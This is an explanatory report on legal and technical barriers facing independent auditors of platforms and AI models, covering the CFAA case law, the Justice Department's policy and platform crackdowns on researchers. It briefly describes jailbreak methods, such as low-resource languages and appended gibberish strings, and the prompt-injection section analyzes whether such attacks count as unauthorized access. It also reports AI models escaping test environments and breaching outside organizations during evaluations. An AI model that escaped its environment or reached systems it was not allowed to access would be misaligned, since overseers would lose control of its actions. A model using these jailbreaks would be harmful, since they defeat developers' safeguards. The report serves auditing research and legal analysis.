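# Legal and access barriers facing independent AI auditors, from platforms to frontier models

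## Independent auditors and the access they need

An independent auditor is a person or organization that tests a technology company's system but is not employed, owned or directed by the company. Academics, journalists, nonprofit groups and some government institutes do this work. They have investigated whether a video app recommends more of one party's politics than the other's, and whether chatbots give voters wrong information. They need access to the system to do this, and the company usually controls that access.

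In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the first "audit studies", field experiments to detect racial discrimination in housing. A later version sends employers pairs of equally good résumés, one from an "Emily" and one from a "Lakisha", and compares the replies. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying the same design to internet platforms. A housing audit estimated discrimination across many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually, whereas an audit of web search in a country where Google has 98% of the market mainly examines one company. They expected such targets to organize against audits, making the work harder than it had been for the housing researchers.

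### What counts as an audit

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with accountability as its purpose. This excludes a study of bias in a toy model that the researchers trained themselves, because it has no real target. It also excludes research whose measurements nobody compares with a standard and nobody could use to hold a company accountable. The standard can be loose, such as a published set of AI principles, or exact, such as the four-fifths rule in US employment practice, under which no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's rate.

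*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyzes an AI system or the organization running it, and "verification" for checking whether one specific claim is true. An audit can draw on both.

Who does the testing matters as much as what they do. In a company self-assessment, employees test their employer's product. They can see nearly everything, but they report to people who may not want to hear the result. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *Outsider Oversight* that Google dismissed members of its own AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. A hired contractor is a little more independent, but the company still pays for the work and may control publication. Raji and colleagues give the example of HireVue, a hiring software company, whose audit by the consultancy ORCAA led to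 conflicting accounts of the findings.

An independent audit is one that the audited company did not commission. The standard example is *Gender Shades*, a test of face recognition by the Algorithmic Justice League. Before it, the US government's regular test of face recognition products did not measure differences between demographic groups, so for years it did not detect that some products misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

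Researchers use conflicting labels for a contractor whom a company hires to test its product. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, call the contractor's work a second-party audit and reserve "third-party" for people with no contract at all. Birhane and colleagues call the same contractor an internal auditor, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses "external". Under the older convention that Raji and colleagues describe, the contractor can count as a third party, like the nonprofit that Facebook hired in 2018 to assess how its entry into Myanmar had affected human rights.

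Labels for auditors are meant to show who directs the work, which is hard to determine when an outsider has signed an access agreement with the company. A strict no-contract rule would disqualify that person, but a definition of independence as freedom from the company's direction might not, depending on the agreement's terms. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies that share non-public information usually do so through individually negotiated contracts. The public rarely sees the terms, and the developer can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

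Some writers reserve the word "audit" for work done with formal access, as *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) does. This has some merit, because a tester who sees little of a system can give little assurance about it. But under this rule, unless a law compels access, only people whom the company admits could audit it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes the trade-off between outsiders, who may lack the data, and insiders, who may have a conflict of interest.

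### How outsiders test a system

The simplest way to study a platform is scraping, which means using a program to collect data from its web pages. In 2014, a journalist at *The Atlantic* scraped Netflix's category pages and counted 76,897 film micro-genres. Scraping works well for material that anyone can see, but auditors can learn little from it about what a platform shows a particular person.

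Auditors create test accounts, also called sock puppets, which are programs that pose as users. For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) opened 21 new TikTok accounts a week from April to November 2024, on phones that gave false locations in New York, Texas and Georgia. Each partisan account first watched up to 400 videos favoring one party, then spent six days watching whatever the feed recommended. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations that matched their party than accounts trained on Democratic ones, and differences in likes, views or followers did not explain the gap. The team concedes in *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* that the comparison is weakened by a difference in the training videos, since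 the Republican ones came more often from independent creators and the Democratic ones from officeholders. Week-old accounts also cannot show what TikTok recommends to someone who has used the app for years.

In data donation, users volunteer a record of what a platform showed them, often through a browser extension. An auditor who suspects that housing ads reach fewer Black users could recruit Black and white volunteers and compare their records. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) reports that such tools had worked only on desktop computers at the time, so they missed what people saw on their phones.

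An AI model has no feed to record, so auditors use scripted queries, sending it a prepared set of questions, usually through its API, the interface that lets other programs use it. In the fall of 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on the logistics of voting. McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude got about one in three wrong, replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test ran through its developer interface. The nonprofit answered that the web version had given comparable results. Outsiders have trouble settling such disputes because only the company knows which safeguards were running.

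Red teaming is a less orderly method, in which a tester tries to make the system fail or misbehave to find its flaws, including ones nobody has thought to list. One common tool is the jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model produce output that its safeguards are meant to prevent. Outside researchers have found, for example, that a request can get past a model's safeguards if it is written in a language for which the model had little training text. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites this as one of many findings outsiders made after models were released.

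### Why a chatbot is harder to observe than a website

Anyone can use a search engine without logging in, and many social media posts are open to all. Longpre and colleagues point out that the prominent AI models require an account and that their outputs are not publicly visible. The company can therefore stop an auditor's testing by suspending the account. Because outputs are private, auditors can collect answers to their own questions but cannot scrape the answers that millions of other people got.

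Data donation avoids some of these barriers. For *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria donated 202,590 conversations, which they had downloaded with OpenAI's export feature. The method depends on the company offering an export, or on a law that entitles users to one. Donors also select themselves, and much of what they give may be unusable. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of AI companions, began with 553 donated transcripts and kept 145 after excluding short conversations and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity.

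A model can also change while someone is studying it. In 2025 the Grok chatbot on the social network X ran three times with an altered system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before users type anything. The company, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for less obvious changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 model endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve models) and recorded the probabilities returned for the first token, or word fragment, of the reply. In an unchanged model, those probabilities vary around a steady average, so a lasting shift in the average suggests that something has changed.

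They found 37 likely changes, 34 of them on open-weight models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) anyone can download and run. The result is therefore better evidence about the firms that host such models than about the companies whose models are closed. The test also cannot distinguish a retrained model from a new set of chips, and it works only if the provider reveals the probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large gateway did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output text. Such changes matter to auditors because, according to Brundage and colleagues, an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

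When a chatbot declines to answer, a filter may have blocked the question, the model may have refused it, or the user interface may have cut off the reply. Longpre and colleagues note that outside testers of a closed system have difficulty telling which of these happened.

### Two traditions of testing

The people who test AI come from two traditions, and they want different things from a company.

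Algorithmic accountability audits descend from the housing studies. They look for discrimination and other harms in systems already in use, such as the Rotterdam welfare-fraud system that often labeled immigrants as fraudsters. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers on auditing from 2018 to 2022 and found that only some audits led to consequences for the system or its owner. Auditors in this tradition want to test the system as the public encounters it, learn how it treated different groups, and publish their findings without retaliation. Many have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs.

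Dangerous-capability testing assesses whether a model could cause harm, either on its own or if someone misused it, for example by carrying out a cyberattack or helping somebody make a biological weapon. Developers and government institutes often run these tests before release, and *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) raises the possibility of running them at checkpoints during training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) sets out two premises behind this testing. The first is that a model which does not show a capability under test probably cannot cause harm with it. The second is that milder forms of a dangerous capability will appear before the dangerous form does.

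How well testers can support the first premise depends on their access. When a model refuses to discuss pathogens, testers learn nothing about what it could say without its safeguards. They therefore want a version with the safeguards off, enough time, and sometimes white-box access, which is the ability to inspect or modify the weights and internal computations. Early access can help. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart found safety problems that developers then fixed before launch.

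*Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the AI-ethics and AI-safety communities, which roughly match these traditions, as often opposed. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared papers from both and found that about three quarters on each side dealt with whether safety claims rest on adequate evidence. Despite this shared concern, the two communities need different kinds of access. Two weeks with an unreleased model are of little use to someone who studies how a product treats its users, while a protected account on the public product does not help someone who needs the model before release.

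### Four kinds of barrier

The state or the company can obstruct an auditor through rules, software or silence.

| Barrier | Who sets it | Typical form | What the auditor risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public law | Legislatures and courts | Bans on unauthorized access to computers and on circumventing technical controls | Lawsuit or prosecution |
| Private contract | The company | Terms of service | Claim for breach, loss of the account |
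| Technical enforcement | The company | Bot detection, rate limits, account suspension | Lost access, spoiled data |
| Withheld information | The company | Undisclosed training data, weights or usage records | Findings that stop at the outputs |

In the United States, the main public laws that can restrict auditors are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits accessing computers without authorization, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans circumventing technical controls on access to copyrighted works. Terms of service are the contract a user accepts when opening an account. For an AI system, they include a usage policy that lists forbidden uses. A red teamer may have to violate that policy to test whether the safeguards work.

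Each of these barriers can affect researchers even if it is never used against them. Those who fear the consequences may drop a project or withhold their results, which is called a chilling effect. Proposals for protection usually cover good-faith research, which is testing done to find and fix flaws in a way designed to avoid harm.

A company that promises in writing not to sue good-faith researchers can still close their accounts. Suppose a researcher covered by such a promise tests whether the company's chatbot will give instructions for self-harm. She sends two hundred jailbreaks in an afternoon, and an automated filter closes her account. The promise protects her from a lawsuit, but she can't continue her study. To address this gap, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies in 2024 for two separate promises, one not to take legal action against good-faith researchers and one not to close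 their accounts.

Software also ended the TikTok study early. The team had planned to collect data until after the presidential inauguration in January 2025, but had to stop when TikTok stepped up its bot detection after November 11, 2024. Bot detection and internet outages had already spoiled some earlier runs, and only 323 of the 567 attempts were usable. The team could measure the skew in the feed but couldn't tell whether anyone at TikTok had designed it, because any evidence of that would be inside the company.

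Withheld information was the only barrier the AI-companion study faced. The researchers used transcripts donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, so they had no accounts for either company to close. But the transcripts did not record how the user or the company had configured each companion, so they could show what a companion replied but not how far its settings shaped the reply.

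## When testing counts as unauthorized access under computer-fraud law

Congress wrote the first version of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1984 to punish people who break into computers. Auditors open accounts under false names, run programs that copy web pages, or type prompts that a company forbids, but they rarely do anything that resembles a break-in. Whether any of this is a federal offense depends on a few vague words in the statute, which courts have read more narrowly since 2020.

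### The words of the statute

The provision that matters most to auditors is Section 1030(a)(2)(C) of Title 18 of the US Code. It applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information from a protected computer. Courts treat practically every computer on the internet as protected.

Congress did not define "without authorization", and most courts take it to mean without permission. Congress defined "exceeds authorized access" as using permitted access to a computer to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". One appeals court explained that the first term covers outside hackers, who have no right to be in the system at all, and the second covers inside hackers, who have some access and go beyond it.

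A first offense carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for financial gain, the information was worth more than $5,000, or the access furthered another crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as fraud). Attempts carry the same penalties. Prosecutors do not have to prove a bad motive or any harm.

The CFAA also gives victims two years to sue for compensation and a court order. In most disputes with researchers, a company would have to show a loss of at least $5,000 in one year. Loss includes the cost of responding to the offense, assessing damage and restoring the system, plus revenue lost while the service was down. A company might try to reach $5,000 by adding up the hours its engineers spent investigating a researcher. But as Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar point out in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024), the Supreme Court has indicated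 that the loss must come from the kind of technological harm that hacking causes.

The CFAA's $5,000 loss threshold can decide a case. In July 2024 a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had violated the act in a dispute with the airline Ryanair over screen scraping. In January 2025 the judge threw out the verdict because Ryanair had not proved enough qualifying loss.

### How a contract could define a crime

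Terms of service often ban false information, fake accounts and automated collection. If permission to use a website depends on obeying its terms, anyone who breaks a term loses permission, and any further use is unauthorized access. A professor who had been using a job site lawfully for research would then commit a federal crime by continuing after the site added a ban on research to its terms.

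Many courts read "exceeds authorized access" this way. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) describes how the CFAA also became an unusually powerful civil claim against people who had broken a website's terms. Other courts found a violation only if the user had bypassed a technical barrier, and the federal appeals courts remained split until 2021.

### Sandvig v. Barr: fake profiles on job sites

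In June 2016, four academics and a journalism nonprofit sued the US government over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Two years earlier, one of the academics, Christian Sandvig, had proposed auditing platforms in the style of the housing studies. By 2020 the only plaintiffs who still had a live claim were Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University who wanted to test whether hiring websites discriminate.

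They planned to post fictitious jobs, create fictitious job seekers, and check whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked the candidates. They named LinkedIn, Monster, Glassdoor and Entelo as possible targets. Each fake profile or posting would state that it was not real, and the researchers would pay any fees the sites required. They acknowledged that the plan violated terms against false information, but argued that prosecuting them for it would violate the First Amendment.

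The government replied that the plaintiffs had no reason to fear prosecution, since its guidance cautioned against bringing such cases. But the head of the Justice Department's computer crime section testified that a prosecution on similar facts was not impossible, and the judge found the threat credible enough for the case to proceed.

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the CFAA. The judge divided the internet into public areas, which anyone can enter without authorization, and private areas, which require permission. The government argued that a homepage notice making entry conditional on accepting the terms would make the rest of a site private, but the court disagreed. It reasoned that terms of service are long, changeable and seldom read, so they give poor warning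 of criminal liability. Enforcing them through criminal law would also risk "turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". The judge also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

The judge found that the researchers' plan was not a crime, so he dismissed their case as moot without deciding whether the First Amendment protected the plan. His decision does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia, as the law firm ZwillGen noted at the time. He also said that breaching a website's terms might still lead to civil liability under other laws. Because no website had sent the researchers a cease-and-desist letter, he left open whether such a letter could make further visits count as unauthorized access.

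### Van Buren v. United States: gates up or down

The Supreme Court took up the CFAA a year later, in a case unrelated to research. Nathan Van Buren, a police officer in Georgia, used his valid login to search a police database for a man who was paying him. The request was part of an FBI sting, and a jury convicted him of exceeding his authorized access.

The Court reversed the conviction in 2021 because Van Buren was entitled to use the database, even though his reason for using it was improper. The Court described its test as a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. A user either is or is not authorized to access a system, and an authorized user does not violate the CFAA by accessing it for a forbidden purpose. The same test applies within a system, so a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, not by misusing information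 they were allowed to see.

For an auditor, this removes most of the computer-fraud risk of breaking terms on how a service may be used, but leaves some doubt about terms on who may access it. In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can too. The judge in *Sandvig* had ruled that terms of service do not count, but a court elsewhere could still disagree.

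Before the decision, *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) predicted that a narrow reading would improve security, because companies could no longer rely on their terms to deter attacks and would turn to technical defenses. Auditors might not benefit, since a company could accuse them of bypassing each new barrier.

### hiQ v. LinkedIn: public pages and a lost contract claim

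hiQ Labs was a small company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their workers might quit. In 2017 LinkedIn sent it a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block its programs. hiQ sued to keep its access. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a preliminary injunction in its favor. The Supreme Court told the judges to reconsider after *Van Buren*, and in 2022 they reached the same result.

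In hiQ v. LinkedIn, the court reasoned that the phrase "without authorization" makes sense only where people normally need permission. Nobody needs permission to open a public LinkedIn page, and the judges doubted that a letter to one visitor could change that. The ruling was preliminary. The court found that hiQ had raised serious questions about whether the CFAA applied, but it did not make a final judgment on the issue.

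hiQ then lost on contract. In November 2022 the trial court ruled that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, both by scraping and by using contractors who set up fake accounts. The next month hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000 and a permanent ban on scraping the site. A researcher who reads only the appeals ruling could easily come away thinking that scraping public pages is safe. It's much safer than it was under the CFAA, but a company can use a contract claim to stop the same work.

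### The Justice Department's charging policy

On May 19, 2022, the Justice Department gave federal prosecutors new instructions on the CFAA. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that prosecutors "should decline prosecution" if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. Under the department's definition, which Longpre and colleagues reproduce, the person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to promote security or safety.

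This definition fits a tester who discovers that a chatbot leaks one customer's messages to another, but it may not fit one who discovers that a chatbot ranks job applicants by race, because most people would not call bias a security flaw. Longpre and colleagues had to widen the definition to apply it to AI research in general. HackerOne, a company that runs reward programs for people who report flaws, has asked the department how the policy applies to AI. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

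The department gave discrimination auditors some reassurance when it announced the policy. It said that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, which is almost exactly what Wilson and Mislove had planned to do, would not be enough by itself to warrant federal charges.

But the policy applies only to the department's own lawyers. Companies can sue under the civil provision without a prosecutor's approval, and state prosecutors have their own computer-crime laws. A future attorney general could withdraw the policy without asking Congress, and Albert and colleagues warn that it "could change tomorrow". The judge in *Sandvig* had already found that earlier nonbinding guidance and statements from officials did not remove a reasonable fear of prosecution.

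### Whether a prompt can break into a model

None of these cases involved an AI model. Albert and colleagues analyze prompt injection, which they use broadly to mean inputs that make a model behave against its designer's wishes, including jailbreaks.

In some AI systems, a filter first checks the user's message for forbidden requests. The system then combines the message with the company's hidden instructions and passes both to the model. A second filter checks the reply. A successful attack gets past one or more of these controls, for example by adding a string of gibberish to the request.

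The law is fairly clear when a tester had no right to use the system, perhaps because she bypassed the login page. She has intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, and her wish to make it safer is no defense. Albert and colleagues find the case of a tester with her own account much harder. She is already allowed to use the system, so the question is whether the model contains other "areas" that are off limits to her.

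Albert and colleagues find support in *Van Buren* both for and against treating a prompt that extracts off-limits data as unauthorized access. Some passages describe a person entering a part of the computer where they have no right to be. On that reading, a tester who only types into the chat window has not entered anything. Albert and colleagues compare her to a thief who stands outside a closed door and talks the resident into revealing a secret. Other passages refer only to obtaining information located in an area that is off limits. On that wording, a prompt that extracts private training data could be a violation even though the tester never left the chat window.

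Whether testing counts as unauthorized access depends largely on how a judge pictures a model. Albert and colleagues suggest that treating it as one large database, with no separate areas, would increase liability. Treating it this way seems at least as likely to reduce liability, because a user with permission to query the database would have no restricted area to enter.

Other scholars are more willing to find a violation. In *Hacking Generative AI*, Kilovaty argues that prompt injection breaks computer-crime law, though in a shorter version for Lawfare he accepts that some manipulation of AI may be protected speech or security research. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* explains that a company might argue that a jailbreak is a violation because it gave the user access to a part of the model that would help with a cyberattack, when the model would previously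 have refused.

Supporters of liability can also point to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website's text box to extract or destroy data. *Ignore Prior Instructions*, an article in the Cornell Policy Review, cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's view that this is illegal because it goes against the software's intended function. The comparison is weaker for chatbots because their text boxes, unlike a website's search box, are meant to take instructions in ordinary language.

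Section 1030(a)(5) of the CFAA separately covers damage to computers. Courts have generally held that merely revealing information is not damage, so an ordinary jailbreak should fall outside it. But slowing a system down can count. In one case, an appeals court found that a labor union's email campaign had damaged an employer's network by impairing its ability to send and receive messages. An auditor whose automated queries are fast enough to disrupt the service for other users therefore takes a different risk from one who sends a few hundred prompts. The main offense, though, requires intent to cause damage. Albert and colleagues also suggest that a company's response costs alone could make an intruder liable under one clause. That looks too broad, since the clause requires both damage and loss.

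They think a tester might also have a First Amendment defense, particularly if the attack was a sentence in plain English. The nearest precedent they found is from 2008, when the Boston area's transit authority tried to use the damage provision against MIT students who planned a conference talk on how to ride the subway for free. The judge indicated at a hearing that the authority was reading the law too broadly, but the case settled without an opinion on the point.

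When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts. OpenAI made the accusation in a motion to dismiss the newspaper's claims, so the court did not have to decide whether such prompts violate the CFAA.

### Automated agents and the Amazon ruling

In the most important recent decision, Amazon won a preliminary injunction in March 2026 against Perplexity, an AI company it had sued in November 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant.

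On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots on the customer's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for the browser to carry out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the judges concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool, and that Perplexity probably had not.

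The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose customers to criminal liability for using an agent, and they again applied the rule of lenity (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on September 10 the court refused to restore the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

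For researchers, the ruling helps data donation most. A browser extension that copies what a volunteer sees and sends it to a university resembles Comet in the way that mattered to the judges, because the university's servers never contact the platform. No court has yet extended the ruling to such a project, and the judges had to distinguish an earlier case over BrandTotal, a company whose extension collected advertising data from Facebook users. A cautious research team would make sure its own servers never log in to the platform.

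The ruling helps a team much less if it runs its own test accounts, as the TikTok researchers did. Such a team is the user, so any access is its own, whether it clicks by hand or sends an agent. The ruling also does not weaken contracts, and the judges noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. They left open whether the result would differ for a more autonomous agent, or for one that contacts a website directly from its maker's servers.

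The autonomy of AI agents is already a practical problem for people who test dangerous capabilities. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes incidents in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and breached the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models got into three organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. An outside evaluator could have the same kind of accident. If the law treats an agent as only a tool, the evaluator who started it might be the person who accessed the victim's computer. But the CFAA requires intentional access, and an evaluator who had tried to confine the agent would have a good argument that she did not intend the access.

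### Four hypothetical cases

If a researcher uses a program to copy 50,000 job ads from public web pages without logging in, the CFAA question is close to settled in her favor in the Ninth Circuit. *hiQ* supports her there even if the company has told her to stop. The law is less certain elsewhere, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether a letter or a technical block can withdraw one person's permission to view a public page. Staying logged out may also help her defend against a breach-of-contract claim. In January 2024, a federal judge in California held that Meta's terms did not prohibit the data company Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. Researchers who study chatbots can seldom collect data this way.

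In the earlier example, a researcher sends a chatbot two hundred jailbreak prompts about self-harm from a valid account. If the company had not promised not to sue her, no ruling would settle whether she broke computer-fraud law, but she would have the stronger argument. The company gave her the account, so she is authorized to access the system, and its usage policy limits what she may do there. The model composes the text she obtains on request, so it is hard to describe that text as a file from a restricted area. Her position would be weaker if she extracted the company's hidden instructions or somebody's private data from the training set. The company would also struggle to show $5,000 of technological harm from two hundred prompts. It could still try a contract claim, or a copyright claim under Section 1201.

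If the company bans her and she opens a new account with a different email address, she faces more legal risk than she did with the jailbreaks, because of *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (Ninth Circuit, 2016). Power Ventures ran a service that logged in to Facebook with its users' consent. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that a platform can revoke a third party's access, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorized access. The Amazon ruling distinguished this case but did not overturn it.

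In the Ninth Circuit, a person who keeps using a password-protected service after the company explicitly revokes permission in writing violates the CFAA. Courts have not settled whether an automated notice closing one account has the same effect. The researcher could argue that the company closed an account but never told her to stay away, and that anyone with an email address can sign up. A letter from the company's lawyers telling her to stay away would defeat most of that argument.

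The last researcher changes a number in a web address and sees a stranger's conversations with a chatbot. If she did it on purpose, the law is more settled than in the other three cases, and she is on the wrong side of it. Her account entitles her to see only her own conversations, so obtaining a stranger's fits the *Van Buren* definition of exceeding authorized access. If the chatbot shows her the conversation unprompted, the case is different because she did not intend to obtain it. She may also have the strongest claim of the four to the Justice Department's leniency, because a leak between accounts is a classic security flaw, provided that she stops as soon as she has confirmed it and uses what she learned to get it fixed. She can lower the risk by opening two accounts of her own and trying to reach one from the other, so that she exposes only her own conversations.

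## How social media platforms restricted outside researchers

LinkedIn finally stopped hiQ with a contract claim rather than a CFAA claim. Platforms can also stop outside research without winning a computer-fraud case by disabling a researcher's accounts, sending a legal demand, suing, raising the price of data, or closing the tool that provides it. Between 2020 and 2024, Facebook and X (formerly Twitter) used all of these methods against researchers or their data sources.

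### Cambridge Analytica and the case for restricting access

Platforms can cite Aleksandr Kogan's collection of Facebook data as a reason to restrict researchers. In 2014 Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, ran a personality quiz on Facebook through an app presented as a research tool. About 270,000 people installed it. Facebook also let apps collect data about users' friends, so Kogan obtained information on up to 87 million people, by Facebook's estimate. His company passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked for political campaigns, including Donald Trump's in 2016.

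Newspapers exposed this in 2018, and much of the blame fell on Facebook for failing to protect its users. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, fined the company $5 billion and ordered it to set up a new privacy program that supervised outside developers more closely.

The people who installed Kogan's quiz could consent for themselves but not for their friends. A researcher who copies a volunteer's feed has a similar problem, because the feed contains other people's posts. Facebook also could infer little from Kogan's academic position about where the data would end up. Commercial firms use many of the same methods as academics. BrandTotal, for example, collected data through a browser extension and sold its analysis to marketers. A platform may struggle to distinguish a program that copies profiles for a university from one that copies them for a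 spammer, because their requests to its servers can look much the same.

Kogan used an interface that Facebook had built for app developers, under rules Facebook had written. He did not scrape Facebook or evade its controls. His case is a good reason to check what a project collects about people who never agreed to take part, who will hold the data, and whether anyone can resell it. It is a much weaker reason to reject a project that passes those checks.

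### The NYU Ad Observatory

In 2020, Facebook's public archive of political ads showed who had paid for an ad but gave little information about whom the advertiser had tried to reach. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, computer scientists at New York University (NYU), set up the Ad Observatory to collect this missing information from volunteers. The volunteers installed a browser extension called Ad Observer, which copied the ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they saw each one. By October 2020, more than 6,500 people had joined. The project also found political ads that Facebook had failed to label with the payer's name.

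That October, Facebook sent the researchers a cease-and-desist letter. According to the NYU Tandon School of Engineering, the company claimed they were violating the privacy requirements the FTC had imposed in 2019. The researchers carried on, and for nine months Facebook did not act on its warning.

On August 3, 2021, Facebook disabled Edelson and McCoy's accounts, according to the school's article *FTC rejects Facebook’s justification for cutting off researchers as ‘inaccurate’*. The Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University that represented the two researchers, said the project's lead engineer also lost an account. Ad Observer ran in volunteers' browsers, so disabling the accounts did not stop it. But the researchers lost access to the ad archive and to CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for tracking public posts, because they had used their accounts to reach both.

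Facebook said in a blog post that the team was "using unauthorized means to access and collect data" (quoted in Business Insider's *FTC slams Facebook for suspending researchers*, 2021). It added that the extension gathered information about people who had never installed it, and later told reporters that it meant advertisers, whose page names and pictures appear in their ads. Advertisers who pay to show the public a political message have a much weaker claim to privacy than the volunteers' friends would have had. Collecting the friends' data would have been a serious problem, close to what went wrong with Kogan's quiz. But in a 2021 letter to the company, US senators pointed out that the NYU team and other independent researchers had confirmed that the extension took nothing from outside the frame of the ad and could not collect personal posts.

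Facebook also said that it had acted in line with its privacy program under the FTC's order, which left the impression that the government had required the shutdown. Two days later, Samuel Levine, acting director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, called this inaccurate in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (Levine, 2021), and noted that the company had since acknowledged as much. He wrote that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and that Facebook would have learned this if it had kept its promise to contact the agency first. He hoped that the company was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims".

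The FTC did not make Facebook restore the accounts. Levine wrote that resolving individual disputes between Facebook and third parties was not the agency's role. Facebook's terms of service banned automated collection without permission, and the company was free to enforce them. In 2018 the Knight Institute had asked Facebook to add an exception to those terms for journalism and research.

Facebook's reason for acting when it did is harder to establish. Gizmodo reported that, according to the researchers, Facebook disabled their accounts hours after learning that they also planned to study the platform's role in the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol. The timing is suspicious, but Facebook had objected to the extension in writing long before the attack. It may have had a real policy against such tools and still have chosen when to enforce it.

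### AlgorithmWatch and the demand that was enough

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, closed a similar project without a lawsuit or even a blocked account. The group says the project began on March 3, 2020, when it released a browser add-on that scraped volunteers' Instagram feeds and sent the data to a database. More than 1,500 people downloaded the add-on. The group compared what selected accounts had posted with what reached the volunteers to estimate which pictures Instagram favored. In *Facebook’s gutting of CrowdTangle*, it recalls concluding that Instagram pushed users toward showing skin and favored right-wing content.

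In 2021 Facebook, which owns Instagram, told AlgorithmWatch that it had breached Instagram's terms of service. Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook* reports that the company mentioned a "more formal engagement" if AlgorithmWatch did not resolve the issue. The group took this as a thinly veiled threat to sue. It ended its Instagram study on July 13 and explained why in August, after Facebook had disabled the NYU researchers' accounts.

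Facebook disputes this version. "We did not threaten to sue them," a spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation, adding that the company had repeatedly looked for ways to continue the project without violating users' privacy. Its privacy objection was stronger here than in the NYU case, since an Instagram feed consists largely of posts by people who had not installed the add-on. Without the full correspondence, outsiders can't tell how much room there was for compromise. But an ambiguous message from a company of that size may be enough to make a small nonprofit stop. Stopping was the safest response for AlgorithmWatch, since even a lawsuit it expected to win would have used up money and staff time.

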